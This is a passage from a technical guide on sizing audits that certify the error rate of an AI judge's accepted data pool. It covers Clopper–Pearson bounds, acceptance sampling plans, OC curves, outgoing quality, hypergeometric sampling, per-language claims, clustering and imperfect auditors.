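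*Hoeffding's inequality* has the opposite problem. It gives the bound k/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which is valid for averages of any independent quantities between 0 and 1. It therefore allows for far more variation than rare errors produce, and its margin shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Certifying a 1% target takes about 15,000 clean items, compared with 299 for the exact formula. Certifying 0.5% takes almost 60,000, which is three quarters of the example pool. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use Hoeffding's inequality on cheap unlabelled items, to estimate what share of all items a filter excludes, and the exact bound on expensive expert labels.

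### Is the Clopper–Pearson bound wasteful?

The best-known criticism of the bound is in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001), which mainly criticizes the normal approximation. The paper shows that the coverage of the approximation's two-sided 95% interval, meaning how often it contains the true rate, varies erratically with sample size, even in large samples. For a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs to 94.5% at a sample size of 591, then falls to 79.2% at 592. It falls because, at 592, the interval for a sample with exactly one error no longer reaches 0.5%, and about 15% of samples contain exactly one error. Coverage is back at 94.8% by 953 items, then drops to 85.2% at 954.

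"Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion" rejects the Clopper–Pearson interval as "wastefully conservative" because its coverage can be far above 95%. It recommends the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40 and the Agresti–Coull interval for larger ones. Agresti–Coull is a simple variant of Wilson that adds about two successes and two failures to the data before applying the textbook formula.

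In comments printed with the article, George Casella objected that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that too much coverage is better than too little, and that the extra length is a minor drawback. They pointed to newer exact intervals that also guarantee 95% coverage but are shorter than Clopper–Pearson. In their rejoinder, Brown and colleagues noted that these intervals can still be 8% or 10% longer on average than the Jeffreys or Wilson intervals. They also argued more broadly that most statistical models are only approximately true, so a stated 95% can only mean about 95%.

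This defence is weak for an audit. Brown and colleagues concede that the binomial model sometimes holds with very high precision, and a random draw from a fixed list is such a case. They also exempt from their advice users who insist on coverage of at least the stated level. An owner who certifies a pool to a customer is promising such coverage.

The complaint about waste is also weaker for one-sided bounds. The shorter exact intervals are shorter because they shift failure probability between the lower and upper limits, which a one-sided bound can't do. Suppose another rule's upper bound V never falls as the number of errors rises, and V is below the Clopper–Pearson bound U for some count k. If a pool's true error rate lies between these two bounds, the probability of finding k or fewer errors is more than δ, because the rate is below U. For all those counts the other rule's bound is below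 the true rate, so the rule fails with probability more than δ. No valid rule of this kind can therefore improve on Clopper–Pearson, and anyone who wants a smaller upper bound from the same audit has to accept a higher risk of failure or use outside evidence, such as a Bayesian prior.

There is also little waste at the target rate if the owner uses an audit size from the table of constants. With those sizes, a pool with an error rate of exactly 0.5% passes between 4.98% and 5.00% of the time. Sizes between those in the table are more wasteful. For example, an audit of 900 items is too small to allow for an error, but a pool at the target rate would pass it only 1.1% of the time, so the last 302 items add confidence that the owner didn't ask for.

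The Jeffreys interval's coverage drops sharply at very low error rates because its upper limit is too low when the sample contains no errors. For those samples, Brown and colleagues themselves replace that limit with the exact Clopper–Pearson one. The Wilson interval's coverage also drops when the error rate is near zero, to 83.8% in large samples, but this happens because its lower limit is too high, which would not harm an owner making a claim about the upper limit.

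### Advice for evaluating language models

Bowyer and colleagues revisited the question for tests of language models, where several recent guides recommend the normal approximation. They simulated 80,000 sets of test results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each and counted how often each type of interval contained the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, and describe Clopper–Pearson as too wide in practice.

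This advice suits benchmark scores better than audits of rare errors. In the simulation, true accuracy was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so only about one simulated model in 200 had an error rate below 0.5%. Good average coverage across the models is therefore little evidence of good coverage at such low rates, where using a one-sided Wilson bound means accepting too many bad pools. The recommended Bayesian interval works much better. With a uniform prior, its one-sided bound is the (1 − δ) quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), which is the Clopper–Pearson bound for the same number of errors in n + 1 items.

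Their paper's full title warns against the normal approximation with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but at low error rates the expected number of errors matters more than the number of items. Even 598 audited items are too few if the pool is at the target rate, because they would contain only about three errors on average, and the normal curve approximates such small counts poorly.

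## How likely is a good pipeline to pass the audit?

A good pipeline can easily fail the smallest audit. If 80 of the 80,000 accepted items are wrong, the error rate is 0.1%, a fifth of the 0.5% target. An audit of 598 items that allows no errors would pass this pool only 55% of the time. An audit of 1,829 items that allows up to four errors would pass it 96% of the time, and is just as likely to reject a pool at the target rate. Factories face the same choice when they buy or make parts in bulk, and engineers call their method for handling it *acceptance sampling*.

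### Lots, acceptance numbers and two kinds of risk

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed acceptance sampling at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s and set out the basic procedure in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929). A producer submits goods in *lots*, groups of similar pieces made under the same conditions. An inspector examines n pieces drawn at random from a lot and accepts the lot if at most c of them are defective. If more than c are defective, the inspector examines every remaining piece. Dodge and Romig called c the *acceptance number*. In a judge pipeline, the accepted pool is the lot, and a zero-error audit is a plan with c = 0.

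The *consumer's risk* is the probability of accepting a lot whose defect rate is exactly at the tolerance. It corresponds to δ, the permitted failure probability, and worse lots are less likely to pass. The *producer's risk* is the probability that a lot of the producer's usual quality fails. A pipeline's owner bears this risk, because after a failed audit they must either review more items or give up the claim about the error rate.

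Dodge and Romig noted that consumers would prefer a limit on the share of delivered lots that are bad. They did not offer one because that share also depends on how often the producer submits bad lots, which nobody can guarantee.

Factories usually set the consumer's risk at 10%, so an owner who copies an audit size from an industrial table often gets 90% confidence instead of 95%. For a 0.5% target with no errors allowed, the audit would cover 460 items instead of 598.

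### The operating characteristic curve

The *operating characteristic curve* (OC curve) gives the probability that an audit passes at each possible error rate. For an audit of n items that allows c errors, this is the probability of finding c or fewer errors, the same binomial sum used in the Clopper–Pearson bound.

| True error rate | Wrong items in the pool | 598 items, no errors allowed | 1,829 items, four errors allowed |
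|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 8 | 94.2% | almost 100% |
| 0.05% | 40 | 74.2% | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 55.0% | 96.2% |
| 0.2% | 160 | 30.2% | 69.5% |
| 0.3% | 240 | 16.6% | 35.9% |
| 0.4% | 320 | 9.1% | 14.6% |
| 0.5% | 400 | 4.99% | 4.99% |
| 1% | 800 | 0.25% | 0.006% |

The two curves meet at the target rate of 0.5%. The larger audit passes far more pools below that rate and fewer above it. An ideal audit would pass every pool below 0.5% and fail all others, but that would require checking all 80,000 items.

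If the audit allows no errors, the chance of passing starts to fall as soon as the pool contains any wrong items. To pass the 598-item audit 95% of the time, the pool can contain at most six wrong items. A pipeline that leaves 93 wrong items in the pool has an even chance of passing, although that is less than a quarter of the 400 there would be at the target error rate.

### Designing an audit from two points

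An owner can choose n and c by fixing two points on the curve. Suppose a pool with an error rate of 0.1% should pass at least 95% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% at most 5% of the time. *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, writes such requirements as two simultaneous equations. It notes that they have no simple, direct solution, but a short search solves them.

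*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) gives a procedure for choosing the sample size n and the number of errors allowed, c. The search starts with c = 0. It finds the smallest n at which a pool with a 0.5% error rate passes at most 5% of the time, and the largest n at which a pool with a 0.1% error rate passes at least 95% of the time. If the first is no larger than the second, the first is the sample size to use. Otherwise, c increases by one and the search repeats.

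For c = 0, the audit must have at least 598 items to reliably fail bad pools but at most 51 to reliably pass good ones, so no size meets both conditions. The gap narrows as c rises, but for c = 3 the minimum of 1,549 items still exceeds the maximum of 1,367. For c = 4, the minimum is 1,829 and the maximum is 1,971, so the smallest audit that meets both conditions has 1,829 items. At two minutes per item, this audit takes about 41 more hours of expert time than the 598-item audit, but it reduces the chance that a good pool fails from 45% to 4%.

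The acceptance number, c, depends almost entirely on the ratio between the two error rates. When errors are rare, the probability of passing for a given c depends only on n · p, the expected number of errors found. Each c therefore fixes the value of n · p at which a pool passes 5% of the time and the value at which it passes 95% of the time. Because n is the same in both, dividing the first value by the second gives the ratio of the error rates. For c = 4, the values are 9.15 and 1.97, so the ratio is 4.6.

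| Errors allowed | Items needed for a 0.5% target | Highest error rate that passes 95% of the time | Target divided by that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 0.0086% | 58 |
| 1 | 947 | 0.038% | 13 |
| 2 | 1,258 | 0.065% | 7.7 |
| 3 | 1,549 | 0.088% | 5.7 |
| 4 | 1,829 | 0.108% | 4.6 |
| 6 | about 2,370 | 0.14% | 3.6 |
| 10 | about 3,390 | 0.18% | 2.7 |
| 22 | about 6,280 | 0.25% | 2.0 |

The audit to use is in the first row of the table whose last column is no higher than the target rate divided by the expected error rate. The same ratios apply to other low targets, but the audit size is inversely proportional to the target. For example, a target of 0.1% and an expected rate of 0.02% also give a ratio of 5, so the audit should again allow four errors, but it needs about 9,150 items. If the expected error rate is half the target, the owner has to audit ten times as many items as the zero-error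 minimum.

The expected rate has to come from earlier audits or a pilot. Dodge and Romig (1941) suggest in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* averaging the results of at least 25 recent lots, and advise overestimating the rate if in doubt. A bad guess affects only the cost of the audit and the chance of passing it. The consumer's risk stays at 5% because it depends only on n, c and the target.

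Klie and colleagues believe they were the first to apply acceptance sampling to data annotation, where teams label data in batches and retrain annotators or redo the labels when a batch fails. They found that acceptance sampling needs up to 50% fewer items than estimating the error rate with a confidence interval. An owner who already uses the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound can't expect this saving, because Klie and colleagues compared acceptance sampling with two-sided intervals narrow enough to give a precise estimate, and the owner only needs to know whether the rate is below 0.5%. An audit of 1,829 items that allows at most four errors passes exactly when its Clopper–Pearson bound is below 0.5%.

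### Planning for a second sample

An owner who finds one error in 598 items might audit 349 more and accept the pool if those are clean. Allowing this second audit means a pool at the target rate passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

*Double sampling* builds the second chance into the plan. In one such plan, experts first audit 624 items. The pool passes if they contain no errors and fails if they contain two or more. If they contain exactly one, experts audit another 624, and the pool passes if these contain no errors. Overall, a pool with an error rate at the target has a 4.98% chance of passing. A pool with an error rate of 0.1% passes 71% of the time, after 833 audited items on average. It would pass a single audit of 947 items, with one error allowed, 76% of the time.

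Dodge and Romig found that double sampling usually reduces total inspection by more than 10%, and sometimes by half. They warned that interrupting the work to draw another sample has drawbacks. They also observed that people tend to like a plan that gives a second chance, particularly after a narrow failure.

### Acceptance quality limit and limiting quality

Industrial sampling tables use one of two error rates as their index, and the difference matters when copying a plan. The *limiting quality*, which older texts call the lot tolerance percent defective (LTPD), is a rate at which a lot rarely passes. The *acceptance quality limit* (AQL) is a rate at which a lot usually passes. In the 1,829-item audit, 0.5% is the LTPD and 0.1% serves as the AQL.

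Passing a plan indexed by an AQL of 0.5% therefore does not show that the error rate is below 0.5%. Suppose an audit allows three errors and must pass a pool with a 0.5% error rate 95% of the time. It can then sample at most 274 items. A pool at 1%, twice the target, passes this audit 71% of the time. At 95% confidence, a pass rules out only error rates of 2.8% or more, which would mean more than 2,200 wrong items in the pool.

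ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), the final draft of its current edition, defines the AQL as the "worst tolerable quality level" and notes that individual lots this bad may pass with fairly high probability. The standard protects the consumer through rules that apply across a series of lots. If too many lots fail, inspection switches to a stricter plan, and if quality still doesn't improve, acceptance by sampling stops. These rules push a supplier to keep its average quality better than the AQL, but they need a long run of lots to work. An owner with a single pool to certify needs a plan indexed by limiting quality, which ISO covers in a separate part of the standard.

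### From MIL-STD-105 to zero-error plans

Before the Second World War, US government inspectors checked every military product. In 1942 the US Army published sampling tables indexed by AQL, which substantially reduced the number of inspectors. *New DoD Quality Assurance Practices* (Richter and Lorber, 1994) describes what followed. The tables became MIL-STD-105A in 1950. The 1963 revision, MIL-STD-105D, had a civilian equivalent from 1981, now called ANSI/ASQ Z1.4. The Department of Defense cancelled MIL-STD-105 in 1995, but Z1.4 and the international ISO 2859-1 continue the system. In January 2026 ISO published the first new edition of its standard since 1999, which covers records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods.

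In the 1980s, the Department of Defense turned against sampling plans that allow defects. A typical AQL plan might accept a lot with three defects in the sample and reject it with four. Richter and Lorber report that such plans led industry to believe that the department would tolerate poor work, and gave Congress and the public the impression that it would willingly pay for defective goods. In 1987 the department ordered that sampling plans accept a lot only if the sample has no defects. Under its *MIL-STD-1916*, issued in 1996, a lot is acceptable only if inspectors find no nonconforming unit in the sample.

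Liuzza and Pap, who both worked on quality assurance for the US Army, defend the policy in *Accept-on-Zero Sampling Plans*. They argue that a contract can't demand fully conforming goods and then allow defects in the sample meant to prove conformance. If a plan accepts one defect in 100 items, the supplier will conclude that the customer is happy with a 1% defect rate. They ask how many employees would tolerate an error in one of every 100 pay stubs. They also want every defect to lead to a correction, whereas the older practice was to pass the lot and pay the bill.

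The example plan is weak because its sample is small. A lot with 1% defects has a 74% chance of passing an audit of 100 items with one defect allowed, the same chance it has of passing an audit of 30 items with none allowed. Allowing errors makes an audit more lenient only if the sample doesn't grow to compensate. Even if the pool passes, the owner can still have every error found in the audit corrected and its cause investigated.

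Liuzza and Pap concede that zero-error plans are worse at telling good lots from bad ones, but argue that the department wants defect rates of 1 to 100 per million, so any defect in a sample suggests that the process has missed the goal. This is reasonable at such low rates, since even at 100 per million, or 0.01%, a sample of 598 items contains a defect only 6% of the time. But if a pipeline has a 0.5% target and an actual rate of 0.1%, 45% of samples contain an error even though the pipeline meets its target.

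Another reply is that a lot that fails need not be rejected. Under MIL-STD-1916, the customer withholds acceptance, and the two sides can negotiate whether to screen, rework or use the lot. Negotiation may settle a contract, but it can't make an unsupported statistical claim valid. Richter and Lorber also found that the order to accept lots only when the sample had no defects came with little guidance and led contractors and government staff to inspect every item, which was expensive. ASTM, a standards body that publishes a civilian version of the MIL-STD-1916 plans, says the plans are not intended for cases where screening every item isn't feasible.

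A zero-error audit suits an owner who expects almost no errors or can spend only 20 hours on the audit, and who can accept a high chance of failing it. Most other owners should allow a few errors and audit more items.

### Reviewing failed pools in full

Dodge and Romig assumed that inspectors would check every piece in a failed lot and correct or replace the defective ones. Engineers call this *rectifying inspection*. It changes which plan is cheapest, because the cost of failure becomes part of the bill. If a pool passes with probability P_a, the average number of items that experts review is

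n + (1 − P_a) · (N − n).

Dodge and Romig worked through an example with lots of 1,000 pieces, a tolerance of 3%, a consumer's risk of 10% and a usual defect rate of 0.45%. With no defects allowed, the sample is only 75 pieces, but 28.7% of lots fail, and inspectors examine 340 pieces per lot on average. With two allowed, the sample grows to 170, only 4.2% of lots fail, and the average falls to 205. Allowing more than two raises the average again, because the larger samples add more inspection than they avoid.

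The saving is much greater in the running example. At a true rate of 0.1%, the 598-item audit would require reviewing about 36,300 items per pool on average, because 45% of pools would need a full review. The 1,829-item audit would require about 4,800. An audit of 2,627 items that allows seven errors has the lowest average, at just under 3,100.

Full review of failures also limits the errors that remain in a stream of pools. Suppose pools of N items keep arriving with error rate p. Experts correct every error they find. In a pool that passes, errors remain only among the N − n items that nobody audited, and a share p of these is wrong. A pool that fails has no errors left after the full review. Averaged over all pools, the share of wrong items is the *average outgoing quality*:

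AOQ = P_a · p · (N − n) / N.

If p is very low, few errors arrive. If p is high, most pools fail and experts clean them. The average outgoing quality is therefore worst somewhere in between, and engineers call this maximum the *average outgoing quality limit* (AOQL). For a zero-error audit, P_a is (1 − p)^n. The product p · (1 − p)^n has the derivative

(1 − p)^(n − 1) · (1 − (n + 1) · p),

which is zero at p = 1/(n + 1). Substituting this rate gives a maximum of about 0.37/n when the pool is much larger than the audit.

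| Error rate of arriving pools | AOQ, 598 items, c = 0 | AOQ, 1,829 items, c = 4 | Average items reviewed, c = 0 | Average items reviewed, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.037% | 0.049% | 21,100 | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.055% | 0.094% | 36,300 | 4,800 |
| 0.2% | 0.060% | 0.136% | 56,000 | 25,600 |
| 0.5% | 0.025% | 0.024% | 76,000 | 76,100 |

The AOQL is 0.061% for the zero-error audit and 0.136% for the one that allows four errors. The zero-error audit has the lower limit because it sends so many pools to full review, including good ones. In a NIST example with lots of 10,000, samples of 52 and three defects allowed, lots that arrive with 12% defective parts average 1.4% defective after inspection, while lots that arrive with only 3% average 2.8%, since most of them pass and are not fully inspected.

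An owner who promises only an average error rate across pools can use a much smaller audit. A zero-error audit of 74 items has an average outgoing quality limit (AOQL) just below 0.5%. If pools arrive with an error rate of 1.33%, 37% of them pass and experts review the other 63% in full, so the average across all pools is 0.49%. But each pool that passed still has an error rate of about 1.33%, more than twice the target. A pool at 0.5% passes this audit only 69% of the time, so a pass is very weak evidence about that pool.

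Dodge and Romig recommended limiting the average error rate when lots lose their identity, for example when parts from many lots go into a common storeroom. Weekly pools of labels that all end up in one training set are similar. For lots that keep their identity, as when a customer buys one pool, they recommended protection for each lot, which requires auditing at least 598 items in the running example.

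The limit on the average holds even if the error rate varies from pool to pool, as long as experts review every failed pool and find all its errors. It no longer holds if the owner instead draws another sample after a failure. With the 74-item audit, three in four pools with a 1.33% error rate would pass within three draws, and nobody would have corrected the errors that the audits missed.

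## Do pool size, batches and duplicates change the sample size?

The size of the accepted pool has almost no effect on the sample size unless the audit covers a large part of the pool. To bound the error rate at 0.5% with 95% confidence, the owner needs 596 audited items with no errors from a pool of 80,000, and 598 from a pool of a million. The sample size depends much more on how many separate claims the owner wants to make and on whether auditors draw items individually or in groups.

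### Auditing a fixed percentage

A common rule is to audit the same share of every pool, such as 1%. The table shows what a clean audit under this rule can support.

| Items in the pool | Items in a 1% audit | Wrong items still possible after a clean audit | As a share of the pool | Clean items needed for a 0.5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 257 | 25.7% | 450 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 293 | 2.9% | 581 |
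| 80,000 | 800 | 297 | 0.37% | 596 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 298 | 0.03% | 598 |

If an audit of a fixed percentage of the pool finds no errors, it limits the number of wrong items, not their share. In a 1% audit, each wrong item has a 1% chance of being checked, so the chance of missing all m wrong items is about 0.99^m, which drops below 5% at m = 299. A 1% audit of a pool of 1,000 checks only 10 items, so finding no errors is almost useless as evidence, but in a pool of a million it checks 10,000, 17 times as many as the target requires.

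Officials in many US states check elections by recounting a fixed percentage of precincts by hand. The MIT Election Lab (2023) notes that almost no research exists on these audits and that state rules do not seem to rest on rigorously defended criteria. *Percentage-based versus SAFE Vote Tabulation Auditing* (McCarthy, Stanislevic and colleagues, 2007) compares them with audits whose size depends on the margin of victory. Suppose a county has 500 precincts and audits 3% of them, or 15. In a landslide, it might take miscounts in 100 precincts to change the winner, and an audit of 14 would find at least one of them with 95% probability. In a close race, miscounts in ten precincts might be enough. An audit of 15 would miss all ten 74% of the time, and the county would need to audit 129 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

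### Sampling without replacement

The binomial figure of 598 assumes drawing with replacement, but in a real audit experts check n different items. The number of errors they find then follows the *hypergeometric distribution*, which George (2024), in *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited*, explains by counting samples. If M of the N items are wrong, the probability of finding exactly k errors is

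P(k) = C(M, k) · C(N − M, n − k) / C(N, n).

The numerator counts the samples with k wrong items and n − k correct ones, and the denominator counts all possible samples. In George's example, a vendor has ten customers, seven of them satisfied, and asks five. The chance that all five are satisfied is 21/252, or 8.3%. If the vendor could pick the same customer more than once, it would be 0.7^5, or 16.8%. Without repeats, the chance is lower because each satisfied customer asked leaves a higher share of dissatisfied ones among the rest. For the same reason, a clean audit is slightly stronger evidence when no item can be picked twice.

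Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari derive a simple formula for a zero-error audit. Suppose the pool contains m wrong items. Each one stays out of the audit with probability 1 − n/N, and if one stays out, the next is slightly more likely to be in. The probability that the audit misses all of them is therefore at most (1 − n/N)^m. Setting this to δ gives the number of clean items that rules out m or more errors:

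n = N · (1 − δ^(1/m)).

For the 80,000-item pool, m is 400 and the formula gives a sample size of 597. The hypergeometric probability, calculated directly, shows that 596 items are enough, two fewer than the 598 from the binomial calculation.

In a pool of 1,000, a rate below 0.5% means at most four wrong items. Ruling out five or more takes 450 clean items, almost half the pool. The wording of the claim also matters in a pool this small. If the owner claims that "at most 0.5%" are wrong instead of "fewer than 0.5%", the pool may contain five wrong items, and 393 clean items are enough. In the 80,000-item pool, the same change reduces the sample by only two items.

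Ruling out even a single error requires auditing 95% of the pool, whatever its size. With m = 1 the formula becomes n = 0.95N, because one wrong item then has a 5% chance of being in the unaudited 5%. In the running example, that is 76,000 items. The same requirement applies to a pool of 200 items or fewer with a 0.5% target, since one wrong item is enough to miss the target.

If the audit finds k errors, the upper bound on M is the largest number of wrong items for which the probability of finding k or fewer is at least δ. In a spreadsheet, HYPGEOM.DIST(0, 596, 400, 80000, TRUE) returns 0.0499, the chance that an audit of 596 items finds no errors if 400 of the 80,000 items in the pool are wrong. If an audit of 598 items from the same pool finds one error, the upper bound is 630 wrong items, compared with 632 from the binomial calculation.

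Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work through an example with 70,000 unreviewed items and an audit of 300. If the audit finds no errors, the upper bound is 853 errors among the unreviewed items, compared with 856 from the binomial formula. Finding one error raises the bound to 1,287, and finding two raises it to 1,668. These bounds hold at 97.5% confidence because they reserve the other half of a 5% failure probability for a second claim. At 95% confidence, the bound with no errors found would be 694.

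Simpler bounds are too loose for rare errors. George gives versions of Hoeffding's inequality that take the pool size into account. In the running example, the best of them would require about 34,300 clean items, compared with almost 60,000 for the ordinary inequality, but that is still 57 times as many as necessary. *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) provides an R package, hyperMCI, that computes the shortest exact intervals, but these are two-sided.

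Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any valid audit that usually passes an error-free pool must check at least (1 − β − δ) · N/m items on average, where β is the chance that it fails such a pool. This holds even if auditors choose each item based on the labels so far and stop when they like. To show this, they place m wrong items at random in a clean pool. An audit that checks too few items will probably miss all of them and then behave exactly as it would if the pool were clean. With β and δ both at 5%, the minimum for the running example is 180 items. The minimum depends on pool size only through N/m, which is one divided by the target rate.

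IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), the international standard for inspecting plant shipments, likewise uses hypergeometric sample sizes for small lots and binomial or Poisson ones for large lots. One appendix compares hypergeometric sampling with sampling a fixed proportion.

### Claims about the pool and claims about the process

The saving for small pools applies only to claims about the pool itself. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari distinguish two models. In the first, the items and their correct labels are fixed, and only the selection of items to audit is random. In the second, the items are independent draws from a larger population, and the claim is about that population. "Fewer than 0.5% of these 1,000 verdicts are wrong" is a claim under the first model, while "this judge gets fewer than 0.5% of its accepted verdicts wrong" is a claim under the second.

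If experts checked all 1,000 items and found no errors, they would know that the pool's error rate is zero. The judge's error rate on items of this kind could still be as high as 0.3%, because 1,000 clean items from an endless supply give a bound of 3/1,000. The 450 clean items that certify the pool at 0.5% bound the judge's error rate at 0.66%. Bounding the judge's error rate at 0.5% requires 598 clean items, even if the first pool is too small to provide them.

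A pool can also meet the target by luck. If a judge is wrong on exactly 0.5% of accepted items, about 44% of its 1,000-item pools contain four errors or fewer. An audit may correctly certify one of these pools, but the judge's next pool may have more errors.

Claims about the process also require the assumption that future items will resemble the audited ones, which random sampling cannot guarantee. A new topic, a new model version or gradual drift can make this assumption false. NIST describes acceptance sampling plans as "one-shot deals, which essentially test short-run effects", in contrast to long-run quality control.

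### Languages, topics and batches

A certificate for the whole pool allows up to 399 wrong items, and they could all be in the same language. Suppose 2,000 of the 80,000 accepted items are in Portuguese, 200 of those are wrong, and all the other items in the pool are correct. The error rate is 0.25% in the pool but 10% in Portuguese. An audit of 598 items from the pool would find no errors 22% of the time, and the resulting certificate would be true because the pool's error rate is below 0.5%.

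Such an audit contains only about 15 Portuguese items. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the sampled items from a group fixed in advance are a valid random sample of that group, even though their number is random. The owner can therefore compute a bound on the Portuguese error rate, but with 15 items, all clean, that bound is 18%. Lowering it to 0.5% would take 517 clean Portuguese items, only 13% fewer than the whole pool needs, although the pool is 40 times larger.

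Lonkar recommends reporting results by language, template and document type, among other divisions, so that a large, easy category doesn't dominate. Plant inspectors have a similar difficulty with shipments that contain several kinds of plant. Under the IPPC standard, a lot should consist of a single commodity. Lane, Cannon and colleagues (2019) consider how large the sample should be for mixed lots in *Sample size for inspection intended to manage risk within mixed consignments*.

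Suppose an owner audits ten languages and certifies each one that passes at 95% confidence. If all ten were at the target rate, the chance of at least one false certificate would be 40%. The owner can divide the permitted failure probability δ among the languages, as with the claims about all errors and serious errors, so that each gets δ/10, or 0.5%. The chance that any of the ten bounds fails is then at most the sum of their separate chances, which is 5%.

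For a 1% target, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate that ten simultaneous claims need 528 clean items each, compared with 299 for a single claim. For a 0.5% target, the figures are 1,058 and 598. Dividing δ by ten adds less than 80% to each sample, so most of the review time comes from needing ten samples. For the 1% target, the ten samples total 5,280 items, which take 176 hours to review at two minutes each.

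An owner who will claim only that all ten languages are below 1% doesn't need to divide δ. If any language is at or above 1%, the owner can make this false claim only if that language passes its audit, which happens at most 5% of the time. Auditing 299 items per language is therefore enough, but all ten audits must pass. If every language has an error rate of 0.1%, each audit passes 74% of the time and all ten pass only 5% of the time. If the owner instead audits 528 items per language and certifies each language separately, about six of the ten would pass on average. Under either approach, auditing more items and allowing a few errors makes passing more likely.

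Samples from separate groups can also support a claim about the whole pool. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari multiply each group's upper bound by its share of the pool and add the results. This lets auditors sample risky groups more heavily, but it assumes that every group could be at its upper bound at once. With 528 clean items from each of ten equally large languages, the pool's bound would be 1%. When each group's share of the sample matches its share of the pool, as here, auditors can instead treat a clean audit as one sample of 5,280 items, which gives a 95% bound of 0.06% for the pool.

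### Several kinds of error

Claims about different kinds of error need fewer audited items than claims about different languages, because an expert can check the same item for every kind. Lonkar proposes separate limits for seven kinds of mistake in financial documents, including wrong amounts, wrong identifiers, reversed signs and wrong currencies. If each kind must be below 0.5% with joint confidence of 95%, each limit gets a failure probability of 0.05/7. The audit then needs 986 items with no error of any of these kinds, compared with 598 for a single kind. Seven separate samples would need 6,902 items in total.

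The split can be unequal. Suppose the owner wants serious errors below 0.1% and all errors below 0.5%. An equal split requires 3,688 clean items. The 0.1% claim requires a far larger audit than the 0.5% claim, so the owner can give 4.99% to serious errors and 0.01% to all errors, which reduces the audit to 2,997 items. The owner must fix the split, like the rest of the audit plan, before anyone sees the audit labels. Owners who compare several acceptance thresholds can divide δ among them in the same way.

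### Duplicates and shared sources

Near-duplicates don't invalidate a simple random draw from a fixed pool, even if all 400 wrong items are invoices that use one template the judge misreads.

However, removing duplicates before the audit changes which error rate it bounds. Suppose the 80,000 accepted items include only 50,000 distinct ones, and the only wrong one appears 500 times. The error rate is 0.6% among all items but 0.002% among distinct ones. An owner who will use or sell all 80,000 should draw the sample from the full list, where each copy counts.

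Trouble starts when auditors draw whole groups, for example by picking a document at random and checking every verdict about it. This saves reading time, but verdicts about the same document tend to be right or wrong together, so the tenth adds less information than the first. Lonkar lists the *design effect* among the things an evaluator needs to know before choosing a sample size. For groups of b items, the standard formula is

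design effect = 1 + (b − 1) · ρ,

where ρ is the *intracluster correlation*. It is 0 if two verdicts from the same document are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if all verdicts about a document are right or wrong together. Dividing the number of audited items by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

If an audit covers 60 documents with ten verdicts each and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 600 audited verdicts give about as much information as 162 independent ones. If all 600 are correct, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.8%, compared with 0.5% for 600 independent verdicts. An effective sample of 598 would require 222 documents, or 2,220 verdicts.

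The design effect describes how clustering inflates the variance of an estimate, so it gives only a rough sample size for a zero-error audit. The IPPC standard uses the beta-binomial distribution for pests that cluster within a shipment. In this model the error rate varies between groups, and for the same ρ it requires 139 clean documents instead of 222. Both figures depend on ρ, which a clean audit can't estimate because it contains no errors to compare. An owner with no earlier data can avoid guessing ρ by auditing 598 whole documents, which is valid for any ρ if all documents have the same number of verdicts. Auditing 598 single verdicts drawn at random is usually much less work.

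Shared sources matter even when items are drawn at random if the claim extends to new sources. Lonkar warns that treating invoices from one supplier's template as independent trials can greatly understate the uncertainty. Suppose all 80,000 verdicts concern invoices from 40 suppliers. An audit of 598 verdicts can certify this pool, but the sample size for estimating how the judge will handle new suppliers is at most 40. Even if these suppliers were a random sample of all suppliers and the judge read all 40 suppliers' templates correctly, it could misread the templates of up to 7.2% of other suppliers.

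## What if the auditors miss errors?

An audit bounds only the errors that auditors recognise. If they recognise 80% of the wrong items they read, finding no errors in 598 items gives an upper bound of 499 wrong items in the pool of 80,000, instead of the 399 it would give if they recognised every error. To support the claim that fewer than 0.5% of the pool's items are wrong, they need to audit 748 items and find no errors.

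Every bound so far assumes that auditors make no mistakes. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari extend one of their bounds to auditors known to recognise at least a certain share of errors.

### Recorded errors and true errors

*Auditor sensitivity* (Se) is the probability that an auditor recognises a wrong item as wrong. *Auditor specificity* (Sp) is the probability that an auditor passes a correct item. An auditor can record an error because the item is wrong and they notice, or because the item is correct and they flag it by mistake. If a share p of the pool is wrong, the expected share of audited items that auditors record as errors is

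q = p · Se + (1 − p) · (1 − Sp).

The binomial formulas bound q, the *observed error rate*. If auditors never flag a correct item, Sp is 1 and q is simply p · Se. The upper bound on p is then the upper bound on q divided by Se, and a zero-error audit needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − t · Se).

| Auditor sensitivity | Clean items needed for a 0.5% target | Wrong items still possible after 598 clean items | Chance that a pool at 0.5% passes an audit of 598 |
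|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 598 | 399 | 5.0% |
| 90% | 665 | 444 | 6.7% |
| 80% | 748 | 499 | 9.1% |
| 70% | 855 | 571 | 12.3% |
| 50% | 1,197 | 799 | 22.4% |

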